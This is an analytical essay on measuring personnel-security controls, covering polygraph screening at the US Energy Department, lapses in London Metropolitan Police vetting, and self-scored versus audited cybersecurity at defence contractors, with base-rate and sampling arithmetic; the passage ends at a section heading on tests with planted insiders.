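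The committee thought polygraph screening probably had some deterrent effect but found no direct scientific evidence of one. Deterrence depends on employees believing that the polygraph works, and those most worth deterring may be the least likely to believe it. A trained spy who knows the polygraph's limits has less reason to confess or stay away, and may also have learned to control the reactions it records. Security managers who believe in the polygraph may relax other precautions. Fear of a false result can also drive away scientists the laboratories need. At one point the CIA had several hundred unresolved polygraph cases, some of which left officers effectively suspended for years.

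McSlarrow compared a failed polygraph to an anonymous tip, which is often wrong but still worth investigating. The comparison is partly fair, and it supports the department's policy of never punishing anyone on a test result alone. But a tip usually makes a specific allegation, whereas in several of the screening experiments examiners could tell that a person was lying but not reliably which answer was the lie. An investigator who follows up the wrong question may get a harmless admission and close the case. Doctors who screen for rare diseases usually have a more accurate second test for people who test positive on the first, but the committee found no such test for spies.

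### What Aldrich Ames's two passes prove

Aldrich Ames, a CIA officer, sold secrets to Moscow from 1985 until his arrest in 1994, and passed agency polygraph tests in 1986 and 1991. His case proves that a spy can pass, so the test's sensitivity is below 100%, but it is much weaker evidence of how far below 100% the sensitivity is.

If the two tests were independent, a polygraph that catches 80% of spies would pass a given spy twice in 4% of cases, and one that catches 20% would do so in 64%. Ames's two passes would therefore favour the worse polygraph by 16 to 1 if he had been picked at random from all the spies who took the test. But people cite him because he passed and went on spying. A spy whom the polygraph exposed in the first year, or deterred from applying, would have had little chance to become famous. Even with the better polygraph, one in 25 spies tested twice would be expected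 to pass both times. The two tests were probably not independent either, since whatever helped Ames the first time could have helped him again.

Collections of spy cases cannot be used to determine the polygraph's sensitivity, because they include only spies who were caught. The polygraph records of known spies were also classified when the committee asked about them.

Ames's passes are much better evidence against the belief that a pass clears someone, because one counterexample refutes it. The committee made the same point with Robert Hanssen, an FBI agent who also spied for Moscow. It judged that if Hanssen had taken tests like the FBI's three times in 15 years of spying, he would probably have done considerable damage before any test detected him. With the friendly threshold in the table, a spy has a 51% chance of passing all three tests if they are independent, even at the generous index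 of 0.90.

### What the department changed

*Polygraph Testing Too Flawed for Security Screening* (2002), the National Academies' press release on its polygraph study, advised the government not to rely on the polygraph to screen staff. The Department of Energy initially responded in April 2003 by proposing to keep its programme, citing the war in Iraq and the campaign against terrorism. After senators of both parties objected, Deputy Energy Secretary Kyle McSlarrow recommended cutting the number of people subject to mandatory screening from more than 20,000 to about 4,500.

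The Department of Energy's *Counterintelligence Evaluation Regulations* (2006) went further and ended general screening without specific cause. Employees in high-risk positions still undergo a review of their files every five years, but they take a polygraph only in five situations:

- the review raises concerns about foreign ties;
- they are to work on another agency's activities and that agency requires the test;
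- they are to move to another agency that requests it;
- they come up in a random draw;
- the department is investigating a specific incident.

The department expected to test between 2,000 and 2,500 people in 2006–2007, while the earlier plan would have covered more than 20,000. Both figures are estimates made in advance.

Someone who fails a polygraph is more likely to be a spy if the test was given for cause. Suppose that one in 20 of the people whose files raise concerns about foreign ties is a spy. With the likelihood ratios in the table, the chance that someone who fails is a spy rises from 0.5% to 21% with the suspicious threshold, and from 4.9% to 73% with the friendly one. The one-in-20 figure is invented, but any file review that finds real warning signs will also raise this chance.

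The random tests draw on the same population as the old programme, so nearly everyone who fails will still be innocent. The Department of Energy kept them for deterrence, quoting the committee's view that predictable testing probably deters less than random testing. When two critics replied that random tests would not deter anyone, the department faulted them for offering no support, though it had no measurements of deterrence either. It also argued that it could not abandon the polygraph altogether, because Congress had ordered it to run a polygraph programme.

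The policy was still in force in February 2009. The Federation of American Scientists lists official reviews since then, including a 2011 study of process and compliance in the Defense Department's polygraph programme and a 2018 Justice Department review of how the FBI responds to unresolved results. Such reviews can show whether examiners follow procedures and whether anyone acts on a failed test, but they cannot show how many spies pass.

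## Vetting in London's Metropolitan Police, 2013 to 2023

An employer seldom learns what the people it turned down would have done in the job. London's Metropolitan Police (the Met), Britain's largest force, has some evidence, because for several years it relaxed its vetting and hired people it would normally have refused. Operation Jorica, the force's internal review, came out in January 2026 and covers the ten years to April 2023.

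### What the Met stopped checking

In July 2019 the British government began a programme to recruit 20,000 extra police officers in England and Wales by March 2023. The Met's target was 4,557. Forces that missed their targets lost the funding, according to STV News' *Two serial rapists among police officers not properly vetted*. The Met also wanted a more diverse workforce. The London Assembly's *Met under ‘considerable pressure’ over its vetting processes* (2026) quotes the review's conclusion that the two aims together had "adverse consequences" for recruitment standards.

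The Met departed from national vetting guidance in several ways:

- From 2018 to April 2022 it did not obtain some or all references.
- Around April 2019 some recruits started work before their national security clearance arrived.
- From at least May to October 2020 it did not search counter-terrorism records or those of Special Branch, a police intelligence unit concerned with national security.
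- From at least May 2020 to September 2021 it did not check former service personnel against Ministry of Defence records.
- It accepted the existing clearance of officers who transferred from other forces or came back within a year of leaving.
- It cut back the checks for renewing clearance, for a time to a search of one police database.

Reuters' *UK's Met police failed to properly vet thousands of officers* (2026) reports that the force hired more than 5,000 people without required checks. STV News gives the exact total as 5,073, made up of 4,528 people with no Special Branch check, 431 with no Ministry of Defence check and 114 whom an internal panel let in after vetting officers had refused them. The last group should be counted separately because its members were vetted. Another 3,338 serving officers and staff had only limited checks when their clearance came up for renewal.

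The reviewers identified 131 people who committed crimes or misconduct after the Met had failed to vet them properly. The two worst offenders were David Carrick and Cliff Mitchell, both serial rapists. Carrick joined in 2001. In 2017, two years before the recruitment drive, the Met botched his vetting renewal and missed an allegation of domestic abuse. Vetting officers found an accusation of child rape against Mitchell and refused his application, but the panel reversed their decision. Neither man got in through a skipped check on a new recruit. The review calls it "extremely difficult to establish a causation chain" from the changes in vetting to the harm.

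### The falling refusal rate

The Met began the review after several officers' crimes became public and an analysis showed that vetting refusals had fallen between 2020 and 2022. The force has released two sets of yearly figures in response to freedom-of-information requests. The figures cover civilian staff and fixed-term contractors as well as officers.

| Year starting in April | Refused, full vetting only | Refused, including partial vetting |
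|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 6.2% | |
| 2017 | 7.1% | |
| 2018 | 6.2% | |
| 2019 | 7.8% | |
| 2020 | 5.2% | 5.4% |
| 2021 | 5.4% | 6.9% |
| 2022 | 9.3% | 7.9% |
| 2023 | 11.4% | 11.4% |
| 2024 | 10.4% | 10.4% |

In the first four years the Met refused 6.8% of fully vetted applications on average. The rate then fell to 5.2%, although the Met was reaching deeper into the pool of applicants and might have expected to refuse more. Chance is unlikely to explain the fall. The Met counted about 27,300 applications in the period under review, and even if they were spread over all ten years, chance would seldom move the yearly rate by more than one percentage point.

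A refusal rate is useful as a warning sign because managers can check it every month without waiting for someone to commit a crime. A fall may mean that standards have slipped, but it can also mean that better people are applying, as might happen when a pandemic makes secure jobs attractive. If standards slip while applicants get worse, the rate may not move at all.

If the manager had included partial vetting, the warning would have lasted only one year, because the rate for 2021–22 was 6.9% on that count, about the old average. The two columns are also hard to reconcile, because they imply that the Met refused partly vetted applicants more often than fully vetted ones in 2021–22 and less often the year after.

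The Metropolitan Police's summary of the review, *Met continues drive to raise standards following historical vetting review*, reports that refusal rates have more than doubled. They did more than double between the 2020–21 low and the 2023–24 peak, but the latest rate is about 50% higher than the average before the slump. Neither comparison shows that the Met is now refusing the right people, since refusing one applicant in ten at random would produce much the same rate.

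### How firm are the estimates of 1,200 and 250?

The Met estimates that about 1,200 people who joined might have failed vetting, which is 4.4% of the 27,300 applications. Its summary gives the total without the calculation. The refusal rate for full vetting averaged 6.8% in the five years from April 2018. If the 2023–24 rate of 11.4% had applied throughout, the Met would have refused about 1,260 more people, which is close to its estimate. The similarity may be a coincidence, but it shows how much the estimate depends on the vetting standard assumed.

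The standard behind the figure of 1,200 is unclear. The Met's summary refers to people who would not have passed "the strengthened standards we have today", while STV News describes the 1,200 as people whom the force might have refused under normal practices. If normal means the 6.8% average refusal rate before the slump, the Met would have let in only about 400 people too many, even if the rate had stayed at 5.3% for all 27,300 applications.

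As many as 17,355 people may have joined without a full set of references, and the Met estimates that 250 of them (1.4%) would have failed. It has not examined every file, so it must have extrapolated. If, for example, it had sampled 350 files and found five failures, the 95% range for the whole group would run from about 80 people to 570. Some of the 250 may also be among the 1,200, so adding the two figures could count some people twice.

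A better way to find out what a missing check would have revealed is to run it late. The Met says it has carried out more than 5,000 missing checks where needed, or ordered full re-vetting. STV News reports that reviewers looked at 730 vetting cases and sent 39 people for re-vetting, of whom 23 passed and eight now face a process that could end in dismissal. (Six cases were still open, one person had resigned, and the Met had dismissed another for an unrelated reason.)

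Eight is far fewer than 1,200, but many unsuitable people had already left, since the Met has forced out about 1,500 officers and staff in three years. Dismissing a serving officer may also take stronger evidence than refusing an applicant. Late checks would be more informative if the Met also ran them on people who have left, because those still in the force have so far avoided serious trouble.

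### The 114 people whom a panel let in

The Met set up its panel to review vetting refusals in 2019, after noticing that vetting disproportionately excluded applicants from ethnic minorities and other under-represented groups, according to Eastern Eye's *Met Police vetting review links overturned refusals to crimes and misconduct*. The panel, since abolished, reviewed 505 refusals, upheld 391 and overturned 114. Vaughan (2026) reports in *'Dereliction of duty'* that 25 of the 114 people whose refusals were overturned (22%) later committed misconduct or were accused of a crime.

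This is the closest the episode comes to an experiment, because the force employed all 114 people after vetting officers had judged them unsuitable. Whether the officers judged well depends on how the recruits they approved behaved, so the 22% figure alone does not show that they were wrong about the other 78%. If 22% of approved recruits also got into trouble, the refused applicants were no riskier than the approved ones. If only 2% did, the refused applicants were eleven times as likely to get into trouble, and the officers had picked out a risky group even though most of its members did nothing known to be wrong. The sample is also small, and the 95% confidence interval for the 22% is 15% to 30%.

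If the 25 are among the 131 known offenders, the published totals leave 106 offenders among the other 8,297 people with limited checks, or 1.3%. The rate in the panel's group was roughly 17 times as high. This is weaker evidence for the vetting officers' judgement than it would be if the reviewers had searched both groups equally hard and counted the same things, since the 25 include people who were only accused. The 8,297 are also a poor comparison group because they include long-serving staff and people who might have failed a complete check.

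A proper comparison group would be recruits who passed full vetting, joined in the same months as the 114 and did similar jobs. Recruits who only just passed would be best, since they most resemble people who only just failed.

Everyone in the comparison also needs to have had the same amount of time to offend. If the 114 had served four years on average, a 22% total would mean about 6% a year. A group with the same yearly rate but only two years of service would show a total of 12%. Comparing the 114 with that group would make the refusals look better justified than they were. A comparison with twenty-year veterans would have the opposite effect.

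Closer scrutiny distorts the figures in a similar way. The Met now checks its whole workforce against crime databases every day and has assigned 200 more officers to uncover wrongdoing. Reports by colleagues have trebled in three years. An officer who misbehaved in 2024 was therefore more likely to acquire a record than one who did the same thing in 2019.

Scrutiny can also differ between people serving at the same time. Most of the panel's cases involved ethnic minority applicants, and the Met's own analysis in November 2023 found that it was more likely to refer Black and ethnic minority staff to misconduct investigators (Police Professional, *Don't copy MPS on skipped hearings, forces told*, 2026). Some of the 25 may be on the list because colleagues or supervisors were quicker to report them. Investigators may also have watched the 114 more closely because each had a refusal on file.

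### The 391 whom the panel kept out

Even a perfect comparison group would not show whether the other 391 refusals were right. None of these people joined through the panel, so there is no record of how they would have behaved as police officers. Statisticians call this the selective-labels problem, because the outcome, or label, exists only for people whom an earlier, non-random decision let through.

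The share of the 505 refused applicants who would have turned out badly is between 5% (25 people), if none of the 391 would have offended, and 82% (416 people), if all of them would have. The data alone cannot narrow that range. If the panel was any good at choosing the safer cases, the 391 were riskier than the 114, and the true figure is above 22%. That is plausible, but Mitchell's case is a reason not to assume much about the panel's skill.

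Selective labels also make it impossible to work out the vetting's sensitivity, because the Met can count the offenders who got through but not the rejected applicants who would have offended.

The cleanest test of vetting would be to admit a random few of the applicants who fail, but no police force could decently do that with people accused of violence. A milder method compares strict vetting officers with lenient ones. Suppose a rota assigns files at random. A strict officer passes 90 of 100 applicants, three of whom later offend, and a lenient officer passes 95 of 100, four of whom offend. The lenient officer's five extra recruits include one extra offender, which suggests that about 20% of borderline applicants would offend. With numbers this small, the difference could easily be due to chance, so a force would need thousands of files.

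Evaluators could also compare recruits who joined just before the Met stopped Special Branch searches in 2020 with those who joined just after, since the two groups should be similar. But the review dates the gap only to "at least" May to October, and the comparison requires knowing who joined before the searches stopped and who joined after.

### What outside inspectors found

*An inspection of the Metropolitan Police Service's counter-corruption arrangements* (2022) records that the police inspectorate, HMICFRS, had repeatedly raised shortcomings in the Met's vetting since 2016. Assistant Commissioner Rachel Williams nevertheless told reporters that the Met had identified the problems itself. Later in 2022, HMICFRS examined vetting in eight forces, including the Met, and criticised failures to check references. According to Personnel Today, one applicant whose file it examined had a conviction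 for indecent exposure. The inspector, Matt Parr, concluded that it was "too easy for the wrong people to both join and stay in the police". In its own summary, the Met accepts that Operation Jorica confirmed the inspectorate's concerns.

The internal review added numbers that an outside inspector working from samples would have struggled to produce. It is also more credible than most self-assessments because its findings embarrassed the force. But they were less embarrassing for Mark Rowley, since most of the lapses came before he became commissioner in September 2022, and the review attributes much of the blame to political pressure. The Met has more reason to be biased in its own favour when judging whether the new vetting is any better.

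Outside assessments have been mixed. In July 2026 the inspectorate graded the Met's vetting "requires improvement", though it acknowledged the force's robust line on applicants. The Met now automatically refuses anyone with a record of domestic abuse, hate crime or sexual offences, which is stricter than national guidance. Automatic refusal may well be right, but it means that nobody will learn from reversed decisions in those cases. The Fairfield Review, an independent assessment of the Met's reforms, listed tougher vetting among the changes that were working, according to LondonLovesBusiness' *Met Police still institutionally racist, misogynistic, homophobic and fear the press*. Neither assessment reported a measured fall in offending among new recruits, and such a fall would be hard to interpret. The Fairfield Review also found that too many officers and staff were still unwilling to report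 misconduct, according to Davis and Lithgow's *Key findings from Fairfield Review as ‘systemic issues’ remain within Met Police*.

The inspectorate also found a gap in the records used for future vetting. Since May 2024 the Met has usually dropped misconduct hearings for officers who resign under investigation, which keeps their names off the public barred list. It is supposed to flag them in a national police database instead. Inspectors checked five such cases and found the flag missing in one. That officer could apply to another force, and even a properly conducted check there would find no record of the investigation.

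The home secretary ordered a separate inspection of the Met's recruitment and vetting on the day Operation Jorica appeared. The inspection's findings had not been published by July 2026.

### From common misconduct to rare betrayal

Researchers can study police vetting because misconduct is common. Suppose 5% of fully vetted recruits and 6% of poorly vetted ones commit recorded misconduct within a few years. A study would need about 8,000 recruits in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and a force of the Met's size could supply them over time. Suppose instead that full vetting lets in one spy per 10,000 recruits and poor vetting lets in two. Full vetting then has a far larger proportional effect, since it halves the number of spies, but the study would need some 235,000 recruits in each group and would have to discover every spy.

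An employer worried about espionage might therefore judge its vetting by how well it predicts ordinary misconduct, such as drunkenness at work or lies on expense claims, but this is an imperfect test. Dishonesty, debt and contempt for rules could lead to either kind of offence. But an intelligence service that wants to place someone inside an organisation will choose a person with a clean record, and someone acting out of conviction or under threat may have one too. Stricter vetting for past violence could cut misconduct sharply and do nothing to stop spies.

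If one recruit in 10,000 is a spy, then even if the people whom vetting officers refuse were 17 times as likely as others to be spies, only about one refused applicant in 600 would be a spy. The base-rate arithmetic is the same as for the polygraph.

An AI developer could use a closer proxy for the theft of model weights, such as copying confidential files to a private account. These breaches are probably common enough to count, so the developer could test whether its vetting predicts them. It would still be guessing that people who take a few files for convenience resemble those who would sell a model.

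Of the checks the Met dropped, the search of Special Branch records is the most relevant to national security. If one recruit in 10,000 were an infiltrator, there would be a 64% chance that the 4,528 people who joined without that search included none, regardless of how well the search detected infiltrators.

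## Self-scores and outside audits of US defence contractors

The Met's internal review largely confirmed what outside inspectors had reported for years. US defence contractors allow a broader comparison of self-assessment and audit, because the Defense Department has them score their own computer security against a common list of requirements, and auditors check some of the scores. That list covers security in general, while the questionnaires specifically about insider-threat programmes are usually filled in by organisations with no outside check.

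### One part of CISA's questionnaire

CISA's *Insider Risk Mitigation Program Evaluation (IRMPE)* (2021) is a form that Carnegie Mellon University prepared with government funding. It has 106 questions in three domains: programme management, personnel and training, and data collection and analysis. According to CISA's *Insider Risk Management Program Evaluation (IRMPE) Self-Assessment User Guide* (2021), it should take about four hours, and one knowledgeable person may complete it alone.

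The programme management domain has 24 basic questions under five goals. These cover whether the organisation has an insider-risk policy, can detect and handle incidents, communicates about them, includes insiders in its wider risk management, and knows which assets are critical. The possible answers are yes, incomplete and no, with written criteria for each.

For 14 of the 24 questions, a suitable document is enough to justify a yes. One question is whether the organisation has established a capability to detect, investigate and respond to insider incidents, and the criterion for yes is that it has documented the capability. An office whose drive-blocking software broke months ago could meet this criterion with a good description of the software. The user guide tells participants to disregard practices that have become unusable, but they can do so only if they know about the failure. Some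 questions require more, such as proof that a risk assessment takes place every year, but none covers whether anyone has staged a theft to see if it triggers an alarm.

The answers determine a maturity level for each domain. To reach a level, the organisation must also meet the requirements of every level below it.

| Level | What it requires in programme management |
|---|---|
| 0, Incomplete | At least one basic question lacks a yes |
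| 1, Performed | A yes to all 24 basic questions |
| 2, Planned | A written plan and policy, standards, and stakeholders who know their roles |
| 3, Managed | Oversight, qualified staff, enough money, and management of risks to the programme |
| 4, Measured | Regular reviews of effectiveness and of adherence to the plan, and reports to senior managers |
| 5, Defined | A common definition that business units can adapt, and shared improvements |

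A single "incomplete" among the 24 answers leaves the domain at level 0, which gives whoever fills in the form a reason to round up.

Level 4 comes closest to measuring effect, because it includes a question on whether the programme's activities are "effective and producing intended results". But an organisation can answer yes if it reviews and measures its activities and evaluates the results, even if those results are poor. A company that staged ten thefts, caught one and wrote up the failure could answer yes. Level 5 covers consistency between business units, so moving up to it adds little evidence that the company would catch a thief.

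CISA acknowledges these limits. Its guide calls the result a snapshot and the levels an approximation, more useful for finding weaknesses than for proving a capability. A "no" is much more informative than a "yes". In the first section's example, a "yes" barely changed the odds, but a "no" would be ten times as likely to come from a weak office as from a sound one.

### What programme metrics count

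Managers also want figures to report between assessments. The Software Engineering Institute at Carnegie Mellon, which studies insider threats, groups such metrics under coverage, latency, compliance and impact in *Insider Threat Metrics and Measures of Effectiveness* (2019). A later presentation from the institute, Trzeciak's *Measuring the Effectiveness of a Cyber Insider Threat Mitigation Programme* (2024), uses the same groups. The Intelligence and National Security Alliance (INSA), a US trade association, lists 19 metrics in *Measuring the Effectiveness of Insider Threat Programs* (2022). Few of the metrics in these three sources measure effect.

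| Metric | Source | What it measures |
|---|---|---|
| Share of computers with monitoring software | Trzeciak | Existence |
| Share of required controls in place | Trzeciak | Existence |
| Number of cases opened | Software Engineering Institute | Activity |
| Alerts reviewed per analyst | INSA | Activity |
| Average time from harmful act to discovery | Trzeciak, INSA | Operation, for discovered acts only |
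| Average time from detection to response | INSA | Operation |
| Value of the material taken or mishandled | INSA | Effect, for known losses only |
| Fall in the number of incidents | Trzeciak | Effect, if detection has stayed the same |

Activity metrics measure how busy a programme is. The number of cases can rise because more people are stealing, the software raises more false alarms, or the team has hired another analyst. The Software Engineering Institute lists the number of cases opened first among seven metrics meant to prove a programme's value, but it warns that false alarms waste investigators' time, alienate employees and can make threats worse.

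The average time to discovery has a different flaw, because it excludes undiscovered thefts and so can rise when monitoring improves. Suppose insiders commit five thefts, and the team discovers three after ten days each and never learns of the other two. The reported average is ten days. If better monitoring then uncovers a fourth theft after 400 days, the average rises to about 108 days.

Incident counts are ambiguous in the same way as a log of blocked attempts. Trzeciak treats a fall in detected incidents as a sign of successful prevention and a rise in reports as a sign of successful detection. Managers can't tell whether either reading is right without separate evidence about detection, such as the results of staged thefts.

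The presentation's suggestions for calculating return on investment have a similar weakness. One is to multiply the number of incidents that led to action by the average cost of a data loss. The calculated savings then rise with every case the programme acts on, even if the people involved would never have taken anything.

INSA illustrates its approach with an imaginary company that notices more staff trying to connect portable drives. The company clarifies its policy and retrains people, and attempts fall by 25% over the next several quarters. This is a sensible use of data on a common event, but attempts tend to fall after an unusually bad quarter even if managers do nothing. If attempts average 40 a quarter and chance pushes one quarter up to 50, a return to the average is a 20% fall. A clearer policy also mostly changes the behaviour of careless staff, while a thief may stop using drives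 and take data another way.

In an informal survey by INSA, only 32% of respondents thought they could tell whether their insider-threat programme was effective. More than half said they were working on it. One respondent hoped that training was keeping people out of trouble, "but we've had no reports".

### The 110 requirements and their scores

The Defense Department (which now also calls itself the Department of War) shares much sensitive but unclassified material, such as engineering drawings, with its suppliers. Companies that hold this material must follow NIST SP 800-171, a list of 110 security requirements. Most deal with cybersecurity generally, but some apply directly to insiders. Contractors must screen people before giving them access, train staff to recognise signs of an insider threat, and protect their systems when someone leaves or changes jobs.

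A company that meets every requirement scores 110. Each unmet requirement subtracts one, three or five points, depending on its importance, and a company that met none would score −203. The score is therefore not a percentage. A company that scores 51 has lost 59 points, so it has failed at least 12 requirements.

The Defense Acquisition Regulations System's *NIST SP 800–171 DoD Assessment Requirements*, a contract clause in its 2022 version, attaches a level of confidence to each score according to who produced it and how:

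- A basic assessment is the contractor's own. It earns "low" confidence because the contractor generated the score.
- A medium assessment earns "medium" confidence. Government staff review the contractor's assessment and documents, and discuss them with the company.
- A high assessment earns "high" confidence. Government staff also examine the security measures and have the company demonstrate them.

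Only a high assessment checks how the controls operate, and even "high" confidence concerns the score, not the effect on theft.

### Self-scores that outsiders checked

In 2019 the Department of Defense announced the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, or CMMC, to rely less on contractors' word. The department's *Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) Program* (2024), the rule that established it, required many companies to get a certificate from a private assessor before winning a contract. A company could pass conditionally with a score of 88, or 80% of the maximum, if the rule permitted its remaining gaps and it closed them within 180 days. The department expected 8,350 medium and large companies to need outside assessment.

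By then the department's own assessment centre had examined 357 companies, including its major contractors. The best test of self-scoring would be to subtract the centre's score for each company from the score the company had given itself. These companies are not typical, though, because the centre chooses them partly for their importance or because of known threats and incidents. The centre also usually schedules a visit three to six months ahead, and a company can fix many problems in that time, which would make its earlier self-score look more accurate than it was.

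MORSECORP, a Massachusetts contractor, reported a score of 104 in January 2021. In July 2022 an outside consultant told the company that the correct score was −142, according to the Justice Department's announcement of a 2025 settlement. The 246-point difference covers more than three-quarters of the scale, and a score of −142 means at least 51 of the 110 requirements were unmet. The company did not correct its score until June 2023, three months after receiving a subpoena, and paid $4.6 million to settle the case.

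In November 2026 two related companies, ILC Dover and ILC Astrospace, agreed to pay $13 million over similar allegations. Legal 500's *DOJ Reaches $13 Million False Claims Act Settlement With Defense Contractors* (2026) reports that the alleged failings, from 2018 to 2024, included missing security plans, unimplemented controls and inaccurate assessments. The government did not identify any cyberattack or data breach. Steptoe's *The Cost Of Cyber Noncompliance* (2026) reports that the settlement followed a whistleblower's lawsuit and was the Justice Department's largest of its kind.

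Cases like these show that a self-score can be badly wrong, but not how often, because companies with accurate scores do not end up in settlements. Both cases were brought under the False Claims Act, which penalises contractors who knowingly submit false claims for government payment. The threat of a penalty should make companies score themselves more honestly. It may also discourage some from paying for an outside check, since after a bad result they could no longer say they were unaware of the problem.

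A survey gives a wider but less direct view. MeriTalk (2026) reports that the average self-score among US defence contractors rose from −12 in 2024 to 33 in 2025 and 51 in 2026. Over the same period, among contractors that had filed a score, the share who were extremely or very confident in its accuracy fell from 94% to 89% and then to 65%. Merrill Research questioned 302 contractors in May 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *US Defense Contractors Admit Their Rising CMMC Scores May Not Be Accurate* (2026). CyberSheath, which commissioned the survey, sells help with compliance and so benefits if contractors doubt their scores.

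Only 67% of respondents, about 200 companies, had filed a score. With a sample that size, the margin of error on the 65% is about seven percentage points, so chance alone is unlikely to explain the fall in confidence from 89%. But a contractor's confidence doesn't show whether its score is accurate, and the contractors of 2024 may have been right to feel sure of their poor scores. The fall may mean that companies have begun to inflate their scores, or that they have learned enough about the requirements to see how uncertain their old answers were. The share who found the requirements very hard to understand also fell, from 52% to 40% in a year, which fits the second explanation.

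In the survey, 63% of the contractors that had undergone an outside assessment said they had passed at the first attempt, which suggests that more than a third had not. Almost all had used an outside firm to prepare, and few companies would pay for an assessment they expected to fail. Some may have failed over a handful of missing records, but they had still wrongly judged themselves ready.

### Who checks the auditors

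An audit is better than a self-score only if the auditors are competent and willing to report bad news. The DoD Inspector General's *Audit of the DoD's Process for Authorizing Third-Party Organizations* (2025) examined how firms were authorised to issue CMMC certificates. Before authorising a firm, a private accreditation body was supposed to make sure that it met whichever of 12 requirements applied to it.

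The inspector general reviewed 11 firms, all of which had met ten of the requirements. But the accreditation body had authorised two firms without keeping a signed agreement and code of conduct, and four without verifying that the person in charge of quality control held the right certificate. For all 11, it had not adequately verified that the firm had both a certified assessor and a certified quality lead on its team. The inspector general blamed the department's chief information officer, who had no process for checking the accreditation body's work. When the report came out, five of its ten recommendations remained unresolved because officials disagreed or had not fully addressed them.

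These findings show that the department lacked a reason to be sure the 11 firms were competent. They do not show that the firms were incompetent or had passed any company wrongly. The inspector general was also checking paperwork about auditors, much as the auditors check paperwork about contractors. A more direct test would send two firms to the same company without telling either what the other had found. If one scored the company at 105 and the other at 60, at least one would be wrong. The department could also measure the audit's sensitivity by asking a company to leave ten known faults in place and counting how many the assessors found.

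Contractors also pay for their own assessments, so an assessor known to be strict may lose customers to a lenient one.

### The suspension of outside audits

Many new contracts were due to require outside assessment from November 10, 2026, but the department suspended the plan on July 13. National Law Review's *DoD Suspends CMMC Deadlines and Seeks to Reassess Requirements* (2026) quotes the department's complaint that the programme imposed "significant and often prohibitive burdens", particularly on small businesses and companies new to defence work. *Pentagon pauses the cyber audit rule that was pushing small suppliers out* (Stanciuc, 2026) also cites a shortage of assessors. These reasons don't imply that self-scores had proved accurate.

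The department cited estimates that certification costs a small business $593,800 if it needs an outside assessment and $388,600 if it can assess itself. If the two figures describe similar companies, about two-thirds of the cost would remain without the outside assessment. Much of the cost comes from meeting the requirements and documenting compliance.

The department gave a task force 60 days to review the programme. Its request for comments drew more than 1,100 responses, and over half of respondents supported the pause, according to SC Media's *Pentagon weighs CMMC reforms after industry feedback* (2026). Kirsten Davies, the chief information officer, wants the programme to depend less on assessments made at a single point in time. This criticism of audits is fair, but it applies equally to self-scores, which can be up to three years old.

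On September 3 the department told contracting officers to remove requirements for outside assessments. By late October the task force had outlined short- and medium-term reforms, according to Federal News Network's *RFI offers path forward for DoD with CMMC* (2026). The requirements were still paused on November 18, when small contractors testified to a House subcommittee. The head of a five-person company said the quoted cost was just under $200,000 for preparing for an assessment, paying the assessor and fixing any faults, according to MeriTalk's *Small Defense Contractors Urge Pentagon to Fix CMMC Data Marking*. The witness opposed lowering the standard and argued for marking sensitive information more precisely, so that fewer companies would need an audit.

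Contractors must still meet the 110 requirements and file a score. Holland & Knight's *DOW Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements* (2026) stresses that the suspension covers only the mandatory outside assessments. The government will still carry out some assessments itself, but it will not order new ones at the programme's highest level, according to Mondaq's *DoW Review Pauses Parts Of The CMMC Program* (2026). For most contractors, the department is therefore relying on scores that its own contract clause rates as low-confidence.

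Some companies are continuing to seek certification voluntarily. MeriTalk's *DIB Organizations Continue CMMC Efforts Despite Phase 2 Pause* (2026) reports that 78% of respondents to a survey by Redspin, an assessment firm, were still working towards certification or already had it. If careful companies are the most likely to carry on, certification will reflect who chose to seek it more than it would under a universal rule, and these volunteers' results will make contractors as a whole look better prepared than they are.

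### Sixty access removals and no late ones

Auditors seldom check every case. Suppose a company must close a departing employee's accounts within a day, and 600 people leave in a year. An auditor picks 60 of them at random and finds that the company closed all of those 60 people's accounts on time.

If a share p of all removals were late, the chance of finding none among 60 would be (1 − p)^60. Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p = 4.9%, close to the 5% from the rule of three. The clean sample is compatible with nearly 30 late removals over the year. If 1% of removals were late, a sample of 60 would still include no late ones 55% of the time (0.99^60). To bring the upper limit down to 1%, the auditor would need to check 299 removals and find none late.

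Small samples are even weaker evidence. The auditor in the first section checked ten of an office's thirty laptops. If six of the thirty had the wrong settings, there would be a 6.5% chance that all ten in the sample had the right ones.

The calculation also assumes that the auditor chose the sample properly. If the company picks the 60 files, a clean result means little. The auditor should draw the sample from the personnel department's list of people who left, because the IT department's record of closed accounts leaves out any account that nobody closed.

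Late removal of access is also more serious for some leavers than for others. If one of the 600 leavers could copy the company's most valuable files, a random sample of 60 has only a 10% chance of including that person. The auditor should check everyone who had such access and sample the rest.

### Why audits can learn quickly, and what they still miss

Despite these limits, an audit can support a firm conclusion about a control much sooner than a record of thefts can. Suppose a well-run company is late with 1% of removals and a badly run one with 10%. The chance of finding no late removals in a sample of 60 is 55% for the first and 0.2% for the second, a likelihood ratio of about 300. A company with 600 leavers a year produces 60 removals in about five weeks. A record of no thefts needed 60 organisation-years to reach a likelihood ratio of 20 between ordinary controls and controls twice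 as good.

The audit is faster because controls operate constantly. Companies close accounts, approve requests and record file transfers every day, and each of these actions is an observation that auditors can check without waiting for a crime.

But the ratio of 300 applies to whether the company closes accounts on time, not to how much that reduces theft. Suppose a company expects 0.1 thefts a year, and one theft in 20 would involve an account that should have been closed. Closing every account on time would then lower the rate from 0.1 to 0.095 at most. The one-in-20 figure has to come from studying how thefts happen, not from auditing more account removals. A current employee could still copy files through a legitimate account at a company that meets all 110 requirements.

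In December 2021, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, found that the Department of Defense had not developed ways to measure the outcomes of its Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification (CMMC) programme, such as a reduction in the risk to sensitive information. Without such measures, the department could certify thousands of companies and still not know how much theft it had prevented.

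The department could begin to test whether higher scores predict fewer incidents, because contractors must file scores and also report cyber incidents within 72 hours. It could compare the later incidents of companies that scored well in government assessments with those of companies that scored badly. High scorers may have worse records simply because they detect more incidents, or because they do more sensitive work and attract more attackers. The department would therefore need to compare companies of similar size doing similar work, and to count mainly incidents that people outside the company discovered, such as when stolen files turn up elsewhere. Outside hackers would probably be responsible for most of those incidents, so even a clear result would be weak evidence about insider threats.

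## Tests with planted insiders

Confirming that a company closes old accounts on time doesn't show whether anyone would notice an employee copying files through a valid account. Real thieves are so rare that waiting for them takes too long. Greitzer and Ferryman (2013) calculate in *Methods and Metrics for Evaluating Analytic Insider Threat Tools* that if one employee in 10,000 is an offender, a sample of 10,000 employees has a 37% chance of containing none. An evaluator can instead stage offences and, knowing who committed them and when, count how many the controls catch.

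### Eighteen out of twenty

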